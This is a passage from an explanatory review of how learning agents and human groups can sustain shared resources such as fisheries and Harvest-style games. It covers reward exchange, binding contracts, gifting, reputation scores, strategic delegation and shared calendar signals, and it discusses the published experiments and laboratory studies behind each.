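To the learning algorithm, reward exchange looks much like the benevolent reward in the previous section. Dividing the formula by s gives

own reward + (1 − s)/s × average reward of the others

With s = 0.6, an agent gives the others' average income two thirds as much weight as its own. An agent trained on either version should learn the same behaviour, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which choice is best.

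An agreement to exchange rewards changes what each owner actually receives, so an owner who wants only income can still prefer restraint. In the two-user game, a user that holds back merely out of concern for a greedy partner is left with 15. If both have signed an exchange at 0.6, the restrained user gets 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 and the greedy user gets 18, the same as it would have earned by holding back. Willis and colleagues object that when a social term is added to an agent's reward, the source of the extra reward is often left unexplained, and a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt the new reward.

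*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* proposes the same arrangement for fishing nations, which would exchange part of their profits. If seven nations needed as much sharing as the agents in Commons Harvest, each would have to give up about 70% of its profits. They would all get back as much as they gave only if their profits were equal.

### What a sharing agreement requires

Someone has to measure what each party earns. This becomes harder as the parties share more of their profit, because a fleet that keeps only 29% of the profit it declares keeps all of any profit it hides. The parties also need a common currency that they value equally.

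Something must also enforce the payments. Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, programs that pay out automatically when agreed conditions occur, and concern for reputation. Reputation may not work well for software agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can create and shut down these agents at will, so an agent may not last long enough to have a reputation to protect.

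Everyone also has to agree to take part. Suppose three users can each take any amount. Without an agreement, each takes 3 and earns 9. If all three share their rewards equally, each earns 12. But if only two of them share, the pair takes 4 in total, the outsider also takes 4, and every unit is worth 4. The outsider then earns 16, while each member of the pair earns 8, less than the 9 they would earn without an agreement. Each user would therefore prefer that the other two sign without them. If the agreement takes effect only when all three sign, this temptation disappears, because refusing leaves everyone with 9.

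Unequal parties may also disagree about the terms of an exchange. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3, and the exchange that makes cooperation worthwhile leaves both with 6. If the richer player kept more, it would again be tempted to defect. The paper suggests a neutral "lawyer" who holds the surplus and gives it only to players who cooperated, which could leave them with 8 and 4. Willis and colleagues also warn that cooperation between firms can be collusion. The two-user agreement is a cartel if a larger total catch reduces the value of a fish by lowering its price rather than by making fish scarcer.

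### Gifts did not buy much restraint

Agents could also give each other rewards during the game, without any prior agreement. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) found that gifts helped selfish agents reach the best of several equilibria in coordination games. Harvest is harder because restraint may not be an equilibrium there.

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents in Harvest a gifting beam alongside the usual time-out beam. Each gift divided a reward of 1 among the agents in range. In one version the giver lost the same amount of reward, and in two others the gift came from a separate budget. Groups with budgets collapsed like groups without gifts, roughly between episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Groups whose members gave from their own reward dipped only briefly and reached their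 best results nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

Generosity was probably not the main reason. While exploring, agents sometimes gave gifts by accident, which lost them reward if another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think that this taught them to remove others with the time-out beam, which made them accurate shots before apples became scarce. Gifting fell towards zero in every version. When the researchers switched off both beams, all the groups eventually overharvested, although the agents that lost reward by gifting took longer to become greedy. Lupu and Precup see this delay as a sign that gifts had encouraged some restraint for a while.

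If nothing enforces sharing, a selfish agent gains nothing by giving reward to a neighbour that has already held back, unless the gift affects what the neighbour does later.

### Binding contracts in Harvest

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents commit to payments before play. One agent proposes a contract, and if any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game. Otherwise, the simulation makes the payments automatically, and no one can break the contract.

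In the two-user game, a contract could require anyone who takes 4 to pay 2.5 to the other user. Taking 4 against a restrained partner then yields 17.5 instead of 20, and holding back against a greedy one yields 17.5 instead of 15. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the other user does. If both comply, no money changes hands, whereas under reward exchange at 0.6 each user would pass 7.2 to the other every season. However, the contract requires someone to observe how much each user took, while reward exchange requires observing only their earnings.

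The Harvest contract worked similarly. An agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby transferred up to 10 units of reward to the rest of the group, and the proposer set the exact amount. Agents had no time-out beam. Standard training often failed here because agents had to learn which contract to choose while still learning how to play under one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained them first under randomly drawn contracts, then let them learn what to propose and accept.

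With four and eight agents, groups with contracts harvested more than selfish agents did, with or without gifts, and at least as much as a single controller trained to run the whole group. With two agents, selfish training did best because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way. The contract results are the most direct evidence that selfish learners can agree to protect a shared resource. But the researchers wrote the rule about scarce apples, so the agents only had to agree on the size of the payment.

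Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that, if agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium that rules out empty threats gives the group its highest possible total reward. The proof requires a single proposer, and that agent takes the whole gain. In the two-user game, the other user earns 16 without a contract and would accept a contract that left it with the same amount, so the proposer could keep 20 of the 36. Letting several agents propose can make the outcome inefficient. Capping the payments would make the split fairer but might reduce the harvest.

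*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation among language-model agents in four small social dilemmas. The most effective were contracts and mediators that players could let decide for them. Those games have no stock to deplete, so a contract only had to reward the right choice in a short table of payoffs. In a fishery, the parties would first have to agree on which catches harm the stock.

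## Is it realistic to change what the agents want?

Contracts and reward exchange change what owners earn but not their aims. A mixed reward does change their aims, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could do that outside a simulation. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski considered it while working on shared resources at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form research teams, and rejected it as unrealistic. Von der Osten and colleagues had started from the opposite assumption, that people who harvest a resource already care about it to some degree. Clarifying whether the mixed reward is meant to describe harvesters or to change them resolves much of this disagreement. Software agents pose a harder problem, because their owners could easily train them to harvest less, but an owner that did so alone would lose money to its rivals.

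### The objection

The mixed reward in Zhu and Kirley's simulated fishery assumes a change that would be difficult to make in a real one. A researcher can add a term for the stock to every agent's reward with a line of code, but a fisheries ministry would have to get thousands of people to care about the stock. Dougherty and colleagues wrote that most real commons problems "will likely not be solved by convincing the participants to harvest more sustainably".

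Persuading only some users to show restraint could also backfire. As Dougherty and colleagues point out, the best outcome for any user is to talk the others into restraint and then carry on as before. A campaign that persuaded half a fleet would leave more fish for the other half to catch. They therefore kept the agents' rewards selfish and gave each agent a public reputation score. This approach was much harder than they had expected, but its difficulty doesn't make changing what the agents want any more realistic.

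They state the objection in a few sentences and offer no evidence about persuasion. Laboratory results suggest that the objection is too sweeping, at least for small groups. *Decision Making in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Experiment* (Chapman, 2017) summarises a 1992 study by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner. People with a large budget to invest in a shared resource achieved a net yield of only 21% when they could not talk, 55% with one discussion and 73% with repeated discussions, even though talking did not change the payoff rules.

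It is less clear whether those discussions changed what people wanted. Some participants may have been willing to hold back all along, provided that the others did. Groups that could talk once and chose not to have a system of fines still broke their agreements 42% of the time, compared with 4% in groups that chose to have one. A discussion among a few people in a laboratory is also very different from a negotiation among many competing fleets in an ocean fishery.

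### A description of people or a plan to change them?

Von der Osten and colleagues assume that society has already developed a norm of sustainability, so their mixed reward is a guess about how real harvesters decide rather than an attempt to persuade anyone. They take the idea of mixed motives from the psychologist Paul Van Lange, who argues that people pursue their own interests and those of others in different combinations, and that many also want outcomes to be equal. Their game builds on a 1996 model by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan, in which norms of restraint can survive among selfish users if the people who hold them also punish overharvesters.

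On this view, purely selfish agents are unrealistic. Setting the weight on the stock to zero is an assumption about human motives too, and probably a false one for many people. The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* describes a similar theory, the Greed Efficiency Fairness hypothesis, in which a wish to use the resource efficiently and divide it fairly limits people's greed.

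The same formula can therefore serve two purposes:

| | As a description | As an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What the weight on the stock represents | How much harvesters already care | How much someone makes them care |
| What a successful simulation suggests | Communities with such motives may keep their resource | The resource may survive if the change succeeds |
| What would undermine it | Evidence that harvesters don't have these motives | Nobody is able or willing to make the change |

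The objection applies to the right-hand column. If fishers already care about the stock, nobody needs to convince them, and a model that includes their concern is more accurate than one that leaves it out.

But von der Osten and colleagues do not separate the two purposes. They write that the goal of their paper is to influence individual behaviour, and they suggest that their results indicate when outside intervention might be needed to achieve a suitable balance between profit and sustainability motives. A reader could fairly take this as a proposal to change what harvesters want.

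The description also fits Van Lange's theory only loosely, because the stock signal in the game tracks fish and his theory is about how people weigh one another's outcomes. A fisher who wants everyone to have an equal catch might not mind if they all overfished equally. Inequity aversion had the same weakness in the apple game. A reward that penalises shrinking the stock fits better with Ostrom's account of norms as values that people attach to actions themselves.

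Another weakness is that the weight stays fixed throughout a simulation, whereas people's motives seem to depend on how others treat them. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* describes a laboratory resource dilemma in which enforcing a rule that participants had not voted on crowded out their own reasons for cooperating. When they voted on a rule but nobody enforced it, those who had lost the vote plundered the resource. A fishery model with a fixed weight would miss both effects.

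If the mixed reward describes what people already want, the finding that sustainability is possible despite greed also becomes less useful. It means that communities that care somewhat about their fish may be able to keep them, but it doesn't help communities that don't care, which are the ones Dougherty and colleagues wanted to help. Von der Osten and colleagues call for field experiments on whether people can harvest sustainably even if they are not concerned with sustainability as such. In their simulations, agents driven by profit alone could not do so.

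### When one operator controls every agent

The owner of an automated pump or fishing vessel can set its goals directly by choosing the training reward, but needs a reason to choose one that accounts for the stock or the other users. An operator that owns all the agents usually has such a reason, because it bears all the losses from depletion.

Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) simulated such a case in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*. Four controllers drew water from one treatment plant, each supplying a different part of society, such as farming or industry. At every step, each controller could open or close its valve. An open valve let through 0.025 units, so four open valves drained 0.1 per step. The plant started with 0.5 units and received the same inflow however much water was left. If the water ran out, the episode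 ended.

The designer chose how much each controller cared about its neighbours:

training reward = own water delivered + α × water delivered by connected neighbours

Pretorius and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 1 with seven learning methods. Some methods let the controllers share observations, and three also let them learn to message one another. To compare cooperation with defection, the researchers collected policies trained under different inflows and tested them together at an inflow of 0.055, which can sustain four valves that are open 55% of the time. A policy counted as cooperative if it kept its valve closed more than 35% of the time, and as defecting if it kept it closed less than 25% of the time.

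With a weight of 0, most of the methods without learned messages produced controllers that barely limited their water use, however scarce the water was. A weight of 0.1 helped, but under most methods the controllers still faced a social dilemma. Typically, a controller did best by cooperating unless all the others already were, in which case it did best by defecting. NeurComm, which let controllers exchange learned messages, was the only method under which each controller did better at that weight by cooperating, whatever the others did.

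Changing the reward was not enough by itself, since six other methods used the same weight and still left some reason to defect. More concern for the neighbours was also not always better. At a weight of 1, three of the methods without learned messages had their highest average payoff when some controllers cooperated and others defected.

The evidence for NeurComm's advantage is weak. Pretorius and colleagues warn that some of their estimates rest on very little variation, and a few on effectively a single sample. Their discussion also suggests that the payoffs they compared include the neighbours' weighted rewards. If so, a controller that "did better by cooperating" earned a higher training reward but may still have delivered less water to its own sector.

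A single operator can accept that, because it can cover one sector's shortfall with another's gain. It can also keep trying weights and learning methods until the whole system works. Competing fishing companies can't tune one another's agents this way, and each keeps only its own catch.

### Rival owners face the same dilemma again

The two-user game shows what happens when each agent has a different owner. As before, a user earns its own harvest × (12 − total harvest). Suppose that each owner can train its agent on one of two rewards: the agent's own earnings, or its own earnings plus half of the rival's. If the other agent takes x2, the agent's best harvest is

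- (12 − x2)/2 with the selfish reward
- (12 − 1.5 × x2)/2 with the concerned reward

If both agents are concerned, each takes about 3.43 and its owner earns 17.6. If only one is, it cuts its harvest to 2.4. That makes each unit more valuable, so the selfish agent raises its own harvest from 4 to 4.8. Together they take 7.2, and each unit is worth 4.8. An owner's earnings in each case are:

| | Rival's agent is selfish | Rival's agent is concerned |
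|---|---|---|
| Own agent is selfish | 16 | 23.0 |
| Own agent is concerned | 11.5 | 17.6 |

An owner earns more with a selfish agent whichever reward the other owner chooses. Both would be better off if both agents were concerned, so the owners face the same kind of social dilemma in choosing rewards as the harvesters did in choosing harvests. For reward modification among software agents, this is a more serious difficulty than the one Dougherty and colleagues raised, and it would remain even if changing a reward cost nothing.

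*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies a related game between authorities, which could be states or companies. Each authority represents one of the populations that share a resource. One authority has a responsible policy, which makes restraint more attractive as the resource becomes scarce. The other authorities are greedy, and each chooses how hard its population will extract. A greedy authority's payoff is its extraction rate multiplied by the level at which the resource settles.

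Vahmian and Paarporn find a single equilibrium in which the resource survives and all greedy authorities choose the same rate. The resource level falls as the number of greedy populations rises, although under some responsible policies it never reaches zero. They also find infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is destroyed. If the other greedy populations already extract more than the responsible one can restore, an authority gains nothing by cutting back alone.

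The responsible population responds to greed much as the concerned agent did. While the resource survives, the share of its members who hold back is

(own consumption rate + total greedy extraction) / (own consumption rate + restoration rate)

With a consumption rate of 1 and a restoration rate of 2, one third of the responsible population's members hold back when it has the resource to itself. If the greedy populations extract at a total rate of 1, the share rises to two thirds. The responsible population sustains the resource by holding back more to offset what the others take. Vahmian and Paarporn take its policy as given, so their model doesn't explain why any authority would volunteer for this role.

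### Could an owner profit from an agent with other aims?

In economics, strategic delegation means giving an agent a goal different from its owner's in order to influence a rival. In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm can gain by rewarding its manager partly for sales. A manager with this incentive produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and rivals that know about the incentive produce less in response.

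The two-user harvesting game has the same structure, and it gives owners a reason to train agents that are more aggressive than selfish ones. Suppose one owner trains its agent to maximise its lead, which is its own earnings minus the rival's. That agent takes 6 whatever the rival does, and a selfish rival's best response is to take 3. The aggressive agent's owner then earns 18 instead of 16, while the rival earns 9.

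The rival can of course do the same. If each owner may choose any positive or negative weight on the other's earnings, the equilibrium weight is −1/3:

| Weight that both agents put on the rival's earnings | Harvest of each agent | Earnings of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | 3.43 | 17.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| −1/3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Letting the two owners choose their agents' rewards therefore leaves both worse off than if they could only have trained selfish agents. This is because harvests in this game are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one agent takes less, the other's best response is to take more. An owner could benefit from an agent that cares about its rival if the agent's restraint led the rival to take less too. In 1998 the economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth similarly found that altruism can survive evolution in games where players' actions reinforce each other in this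 way.

The result also depends on what rivals can observe. If a rival neither sees an agent's reward nor reacts to its behaviour, the rival keeps taking 4, and the owner does best with a selfish agent. A concerned agent takes 3 and earns its owner 15, which is 1 less than a selfish agent would earn. The agent that maximises its lead takes 6 and earns only 12.

Learning agents fall somewhere between these cases. A rival's agent can learn from its own catches that the other fleet harvests heavily, and then reduce its own harvest, without access to the other agent's reward function. An owner might therefore gain from an aggressive agent without telling anyone, as long as the rival's agent keeps learning.

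The aggressive agent's owner also has to resist the temptation to retrain it. Once the rival has cut its harvest to 3, the owner earns 18 if the agent takes 6, but could earn 20.25 by retraining it to take 4.5. A rival that expected this would have less reason to give way. The threat is therefore more believable when retraining is expensive or slow than when the owner can do it overnight.

Commitment can help cooperation too. If owners could inspect one another's training, each could promise that its agent would be concerned only if the rival's was. An owner with this policy would still earn 16 against a selfish rival, and would earn 17.6 against an owner with the same policy. With these two rewards to choose from, it would never earn less than 16, though it would give up the 23.0 it could earn against a rival whose agent was concerned unconditionally. But the owners would need to verify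 which reward had been used and whether anyone had changed it after the inspection, so the arrangement would be much like the binding contracts in the previous section.

### Repeated dealings and the survival of concern

Owners that meet season after season could also punish a return to selfishness. Suppose both train concerned agents, and each will switch permanently to a selfish one if the other does. An owner that switches first earns 23.0 instead of 17.6 in that season, but 16 instead of 17.6 in every later season. Switching does not pay if the owner values next season's income at least 77% as much as this season's.

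For the earlier agreement to take 3 instead of 4, the required figure was only 50%. Concern for the rival is harder to sustain here because a concerned agent backs off when its partner becomes selfish, which makes the betrayal more profitable. If it takes two seasons to notice the change, the required figure rises to 88%. Such delays are plausible in a fishery, where a poor catch may be due to the weather.

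Related research on the evolution of preferences uses models without owners. In these models, individuals act on whatever they care about, and the types that earn the highest material payoffs become more common. If users with the payoffs in the owners' table meet at random, selfish users always earn higher payoffs than concerned ones, and concern dies out.

Concern for others can survive if the users who have it tend to meet each other. When concerned users are rare, each needs at least a 73% chance of being paired with another concerned user, rather than a selfish one, for their average earnings to reach the selfish users' 16. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull reached a related general result in 2013, showing that the degree of moral concern evolution favours rises with the tendency of similar types to meet.

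Users of one fish stock cannot easily arrange this, because they share it with everyone who has access. A fishing village that admits only people it trusts comes closer, which may be one reason clear boundaries were so common among Ostrom's long-lived groups. Sethi and Somanathan's answer was punishment, which directly lowers selfish users' earnings. The owners' table doesn't include punishment, so it is a reasonable guide to fleets that compete anonymously but too pessimistic for communities whose members can hold one another to account.

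### How many people follow a rule that costs them money?

If the mixed reward describes people, the share of harvesters who will hold back at their own expense matters a great deal. In *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2013) first measured participants' willingness to follow a rule that cost them money, then had them harvest a resource whose stock depended on how much they had taken in the previous period.

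In the theoretical model, self-interested users preserve the resource indefinitely if it grows back fast enough, so there is no dilemma. If it grows back more slowly, they deplete it. The later version of *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* reports that laboratory groups preserved the resource only if it grew back fast and they had enough rule-followers.

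This supports the view that norms matter, but rule-followers could not make up for a resource that grew back too slowly. Where it grew back quickly, they made a difference even though restraint should already have been in everyone's interest. Perhaps they made the group more predictable, so that others could risk leaving some of the resource for later. A reward that models the norm only as a sacrifice of profit would leave out this effect.

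The 2013 version also found that grouping people by their willingness to follow rules made the resource easier to manage. Kimbrough reports a similar pattern in games where people contribute to a shared fund. Groups of rule-followers kept up high contributions, while cooperation decayed in groups of rule-breakers, even though participants did not know they had been sorted. Without sorting, the two types behaved alike, which suggests that many rule-followers cooperate only if others do. A constant weight on sustainability does not capture this condition.

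In a later experiment by the same researchers, 62.5% of people obeyed a traffic-light rule although they could have earned more by ignoring it and faced no penalty. That is a large share, but the experiment tested obedience to a stated rule, so it doesn't show that 62.5% of fishers would limit their catch where no rule told them how much to take. The result applies better to Ostrom's fisheries, which had agreed limits, than to an open sea.

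Field evidence can be less encouraging. Chapman recounts an experiment that Charles Noussair and colleagues ran at a real pond with sixteen fishermen per session. The fishermen worked in groups of four for four one-hour periods, and after each period the researchers added fish according to how many remained. The fishermen showed no sign of cooperating and behaved as standard economics predicts selfish users will. This is a single study, and recreational habits or the short time horizon could have affected the result, but it is a reason not to assume that the norm is present wherever people fish.

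Chapman's own experiment shows how much groups can differ. In each of sixteen groups, four students who could not talk to each other shared an account that grew roughly logistically. With 32 laboratory dollars in the account, each student could sustainably withdraw 4, because the remaining 16 doubled before the next round. If each took 5, the account recovered only to 27. Some groups made the money last for all twenty rounds, while others exhausted it early. Members of the unsuccessful groups overharvested more often and by larger amounts. A manager who knew only the average level of concern for the resource could predict little about what any one of these groups would do.

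### Groups that cooperate and still misjudge the harvest

Even a group that wants to preserve its resource needs to know how much it can take. Schill, Wijermans and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, examined 19 groups of four people who managed a simulated resource over 14 rounds. Participants could talk face to face at any time but did not know when the game would end. The stock started at its maximum of 50 units, and the largest sustainable yield was 9 units.

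The best plan was to take 25 units in the first round and 9 in each later round. If the stock fell below 25, the group did best by letting it recover to 34 before harvesting 9 again. Everyone saw a graph of how the resource grew, and the experimenter announced the new stock after every round. In questionnaires afterwards, all participants showed they understood the growth rule, but some had not worked out the best harvest.

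Nine of the groups cooperated fully. They agreed on a harvest, divided it equally and kept to their agreements throughout. Yet none managed the resource optimally for the whole game. Some took almost all 14 rounds to find the maximum sustainable yield, and a few harvested too much or too little from beginning to end.

Harvesting too little reduces the group's income but leaves the stock in place, so it is a different kind of failure from harvesting too much. Schill and colleagues treat the optimal harvest as the sustainable one, so their results somewhat overstate how often cooperation put the resource at risk. The more important cases are the groups that kept every promise and still overharvested. More concern for the stock would have helped them only if it had also led them to a better estimate.

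Schill and colleagues looked for an explanation using an agent-based model, which simulates individual decision-makers. They found that members' knowledge alone could not explain the results, which also depended on how that knowledge was spread across the group, who was willing to speak up, and how confident each person was. In the laboratory, when two people tried to lead the discussion, the one who seemed more confident had more influence. A confident member with a wrong estimate could therefore steer a cooperative group towards the wrong harvest.

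Groups in a larger experiment also struggled to find sustainable yields. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups harvested a virtual forest. Only one group in each country settled at the maximum sustainable yield.

The mixed reward used by von der Osten and colleagues gives agents a reason to preserve the stock and also some of the information they need to do so. In every round, the stock signal shows each agent, immediately and without error, how the group's harvest affected the stock. Fishers may care just as much about the stock but have only a rough idea of its size, and they may not learn that they have taken too much until several years after the catch.

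## Can agents learn restraint while their rewards stay selfish?

People who want to preserve a stock can still overfish if they know too little about it. Agents rewarded only for their own harvest might also behave differently if they had better information or learned in another way. Showing agents one another's reputation scores made almost no difference in the one test that left their rewards unchanged. Giving them a shared calendar helped large groups avoid collapse, although it doesn't stop an agent from cheating. Agents trained to take account of how the others learn did best against overharvesters, but largely by guarding apple bushes with the beam.

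### A reputation score that every agent could see

Dougherty and colleagues trained ten agents in a copy of the commons game, including its time-out beam. Each agent learned separately, with its own harvest as its training reward. An agent saw the part of the map in front of it as layers showing apples, walls and other agents. The researchers added a layer showing the reputation scores of the agents in view.

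A central program updated the scores at every step. An agent's score fell when it ate an apple and rose when it passed near one without eating it. The change was larger for isolated apples, because losing one makes regrowth in that part of the map much less likely. The score also fell when the agent tagged another agent. Dougherty and colleagues hoped that agents would learn to tag greedy rivals and leave restrained ones alone, so that restraint would bring an agent more reward.

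They compared three conditions:

- no tagging and no scores
- tagging without scores
- tagging with scores

The scores slightly reduced the rate of tagging but had a negligible effect on rewards, equality and sustainability, which was again measured as the average step at which agents ate their apples. Removing the beam changed the results far more. The write-up lists one trial per condition. If each trial was a single training run, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

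### Why the score had so little effect

Dougherty and colleagues blame both parts of the score. Tagging lowered sustainability in their game but raised total rewards, although they had assumed that violence would go with lower total rewards. Marking agents down for tagging therefore did not single out those that reduced the group's income. As for the apples, it wasn't clear that greedy agents were more likely to get tagged than restrained ones. The researchers suspect the ten agents behaved too much alike for the scores to be useful.

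Combining the two parts in one number probably made the problem worse. An agent that tags a rival to protect a patch loses reputation, and so does the rival that was about to strip the patch. A third agent that sees their low scores can't tell which agent is the threat.

The researchers write that agents failed to learn that they would earn more by treating cooperators and defectors differently, but doing so may not have earned them more. Suppose an agent tags a greedy rival that is about to eat the last apple in a patch. The agent then gains more by eating the apple itself than by leaving it so that the patch regrows and the whole group shares the new apples, as in the earlier example of the five-site patch. A selfish agent thus has a reason to remove greedy rivals, but not to spare the apples they would have taken.

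Agents also won't learn to protect their scores unless others treat low scorers differently, because a low score otherwise has no effect on their rewards. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a further obstacle, the influence attribution problem. Suppose an agent spares an apple at step 100, its score rises, and at step 300 a neighbour therefore decides not to tag it. The agent has to connect the apples it eats after step 300 with its choice at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, those apples are worth at most about 13% of their full value when the agent makes that choice, and hundreds of other choices lie in between.

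Lin and colleagues studied this question in a donation game. At each step, one agent decides how much to give another, which receives more than the donor gives up. The recipient then rates the donor, and later donors can see the rating. Agents trained with standard learning methods ended up giving the same amount to everyone, whatever their ratings. Lin and colleagues' method builds a model of how the others respond to ratings and uses it to calculate how each choice will affect the agent's later income. An agent trained this way reached 99% of the return from full cooperation, with no change to its reward.

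However, that agent joined a population that already followed a fixed rule for rewarding good reputations. The result shows that a selfish learner can learn to take part in a working reputation system, but not that ten selfish learners could create one, as the agents in the apple game had to. Lin and colleagues also describe a 2021 study of the donation game in which Q-learners could see public reputation labels. Cooperation arose only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

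### What happened when reputation became part of the reward

*Gossip Agents* reports much better results from ten agents in the same game under similar scoring rules. Agents lose reputation if another agent sees them eat one of the last two apples in its view, and gain reputation if they stand next to such an apple without eating it. Averaged over ten runs, groups with reputation ate more than 110 apples per agent, while groups without it ate about 50.

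The main difference is that these agents were rewarded for having a good reputation. Their training reward at each step was

apples eaten + reputation

where reputation lies between −1 and 1. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with an average reputation of only 0.2 would collect 200 from this term, more than it got from apples. Such an agent has a strong reason to spare scarce apples even if no other agent ever reacts to its score. This is a form of reward modification, so the experiment can't show that visible scores work on selfish agents. It had no condition in which agents saw the scores without being rewarded for them.

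Its reputation rule for firing would still be worth borrowing. An agent loses reputation for firing at another in good standing, but not for firing at one with a bad reputation, so agents can punish overharvesters without looking like aggressors.

A fairer test of the reputation score would combine that rule with agents whose behaviour differs noticeably. Researchers could add a few agents that always overharvest and a few that always tag low scorers, so that a good score would be worth having from the start. If the selfish learners began to protect their scores, the researchers could remove the added agents and see whether the habit lasted. A control group with randomly shuffled scores would show whether the agents were using the scores at all, and several runs per condition would separate a small effect from chance.

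Even a successful score would depend on conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulation. Agents must keep the same identity, because an overharvester that returns under a new name starts with a clean record. The score must also be accurate. In Dougherty and colleagues' game, the score came from a program that saw everything, while in *Gossip Agents* the agents formed their own opinions and passed them on. That paper assumes they are truthful, but notes that a strategic agent could spread false opinions about competitors. Neither experiment tested newcomers that overharvest or lie.

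### Can agents learn whom to punish?

Dougherty and colleagues wrote their scoring rules by hand. A reader of their report suggested letting the system learn how to assign the scores instead. Lin and colleagues describe a related 2023 method by Vinitsky and colleagues, in which agents observe which behaviour draws public sanctions and train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. A group can then develop a shared standard that nobody wrote down in advance. Lin and colleagues place this method among those that typically depend on specially designed rewards or environments, so it may not be a way to teach restraint while leaving rewards unchanged.

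*Gossip Agents* measured a simpler kind of learned sanctioning in Harvest, with the standard of good behaviour fixed. The fraction of beam uses that hit agents with a negative reputation was lowest without reputation and highest when every agent shared its opinions with the whole population. Agents got no bonus for hitting a low-reputation agent, but they lost reputation by hitting a high-reputation one, which may explain most of the increase.

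More accurate punishment came with greater inequality. Groups that shared opinions with everyone ate the most apples but divided them less equally than groups that shared opinions only with nearby agents. The researchers suggest that the entire population targeted agents with bad reputations, leaving them little chance to recover, so a rule that protects the stock from exploiters can also exclude an agent that made a few early mistakes.

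Learned norms have another weakness. If agents learn what to punish from what their group already punishes, enough newcomers with different habits could change the norm. A group in which most agents fire at anyone who approaches their apples might also teach newcomers to punish approaching rather than overharvesting.

### Taking turns with a shared signal

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, gave agents much less information than a reputation score. Each agent saw its own last effort and income, but not the stock, the other agents or how many others there were. The only other thing it saw was a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and so on. The number was unrelated to the fish and worked like a calendar. The researchers compare this to shepherds grazing their animals on particular days of the week.

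In their fishery, each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the group catches this share of the stock:

total effort / 2K

Here K is the carrying capacity, and the share can't exceed 1. The fish that remain then reproduce:

next stock = remaining stock × exp(r × (1 − remaining stock / K))

With the growth rate r set to 1, a very small remaining stock multiplies by almost 2.72 in one step, while a stock equal to K stays the same. Fish sell for 1 and fishing is free, so an agent's reward equals its catch.

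The researchers varied how large K was for each group. On their scale, the stock can just withstand everyone fishing at full effort when abundance is 1. Full effort then takes 63% of the fish, and the remaining 37% can multiply by at most 2.72. At an abundance of about 0.63, full effort catches every fish in a single step. A group counted as sustainable if its stock lasted all 500 steps of an episode.

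Agents learned with PPO, and the signal had as many values as there were agents. Danassis and colleagues report that it widened the range of abundances at which groups were sustainable by 46% on average, and by between 17% and 300% depending on group size. These are some of their results, averaged over eight runs:

| Agents | Abundance | Steps survived without signal | Steps survived with signal | Total catch without signal | Total catch with signal |
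|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 463 | 500 | 179 | 187 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 5 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 240 | 496 | 70 | 154 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 71 | 500 | 34 | 197 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 22 | 67 | 62 | 80 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 | 500 | 101 | 1,517 |

The signal raised the catch most in groups whose stock would otherwise have collapsed. The total catch rose by 258% on average across the settings the researchers compared, but this average includes groups like the eight agents in the table, whose catch rose more than thirtyfold because their stock had lasted only 11 steps without the signal. When fish were abundant, the signal raised the catch by less than 10%.

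### How a meaningless number helps

The group of four learned a routine in which two agents fished when the signal was 1 or 3, and the other two fished when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another case, two agents had a signal with three values. They took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

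The catch in this model depends only on total effort, so two agents fishing at 0.7 while two rest take exactly as much as four agents fishing at 0.35. Turn-taking therefore can't raise the best possible catch, and its benefit must come from learning. When all agents fish at every step, they face the same credit assignment problem as the agents in von der Osten and colleagues' fishery. If most of them are idle at a given signal value, the active ones have fewer rivals to adjust to. Danassis and colleagues make a similar argument, and it fits their finding that the signal mattered most in large groups and when fish were scarce.

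It also fits the cases where the signal did little. The four agents that took turns caught 187, only 4% more than the 179 caught by a group without the signal, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both catches were well below what the fishery could provide. By the model's equations, a steady total effort of 1.4 would bring in about 260 over 500 steps. With two agents at the same abundance, the signal reduced the catch from 122 to 112.

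The signal does not need to have as many values as there are agents. In tests with 32 agents, signals with 16, 23, 41 and 48 values all increased the catch. The agents also shared the fish almost equally, with or without the signal. But the learning method mattered a great deal. Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable behaviour with DDPG, although Zhu and Kirley's agents had succeeded with it when their reward included the state of the stock.

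### What a cheat can do to a rota

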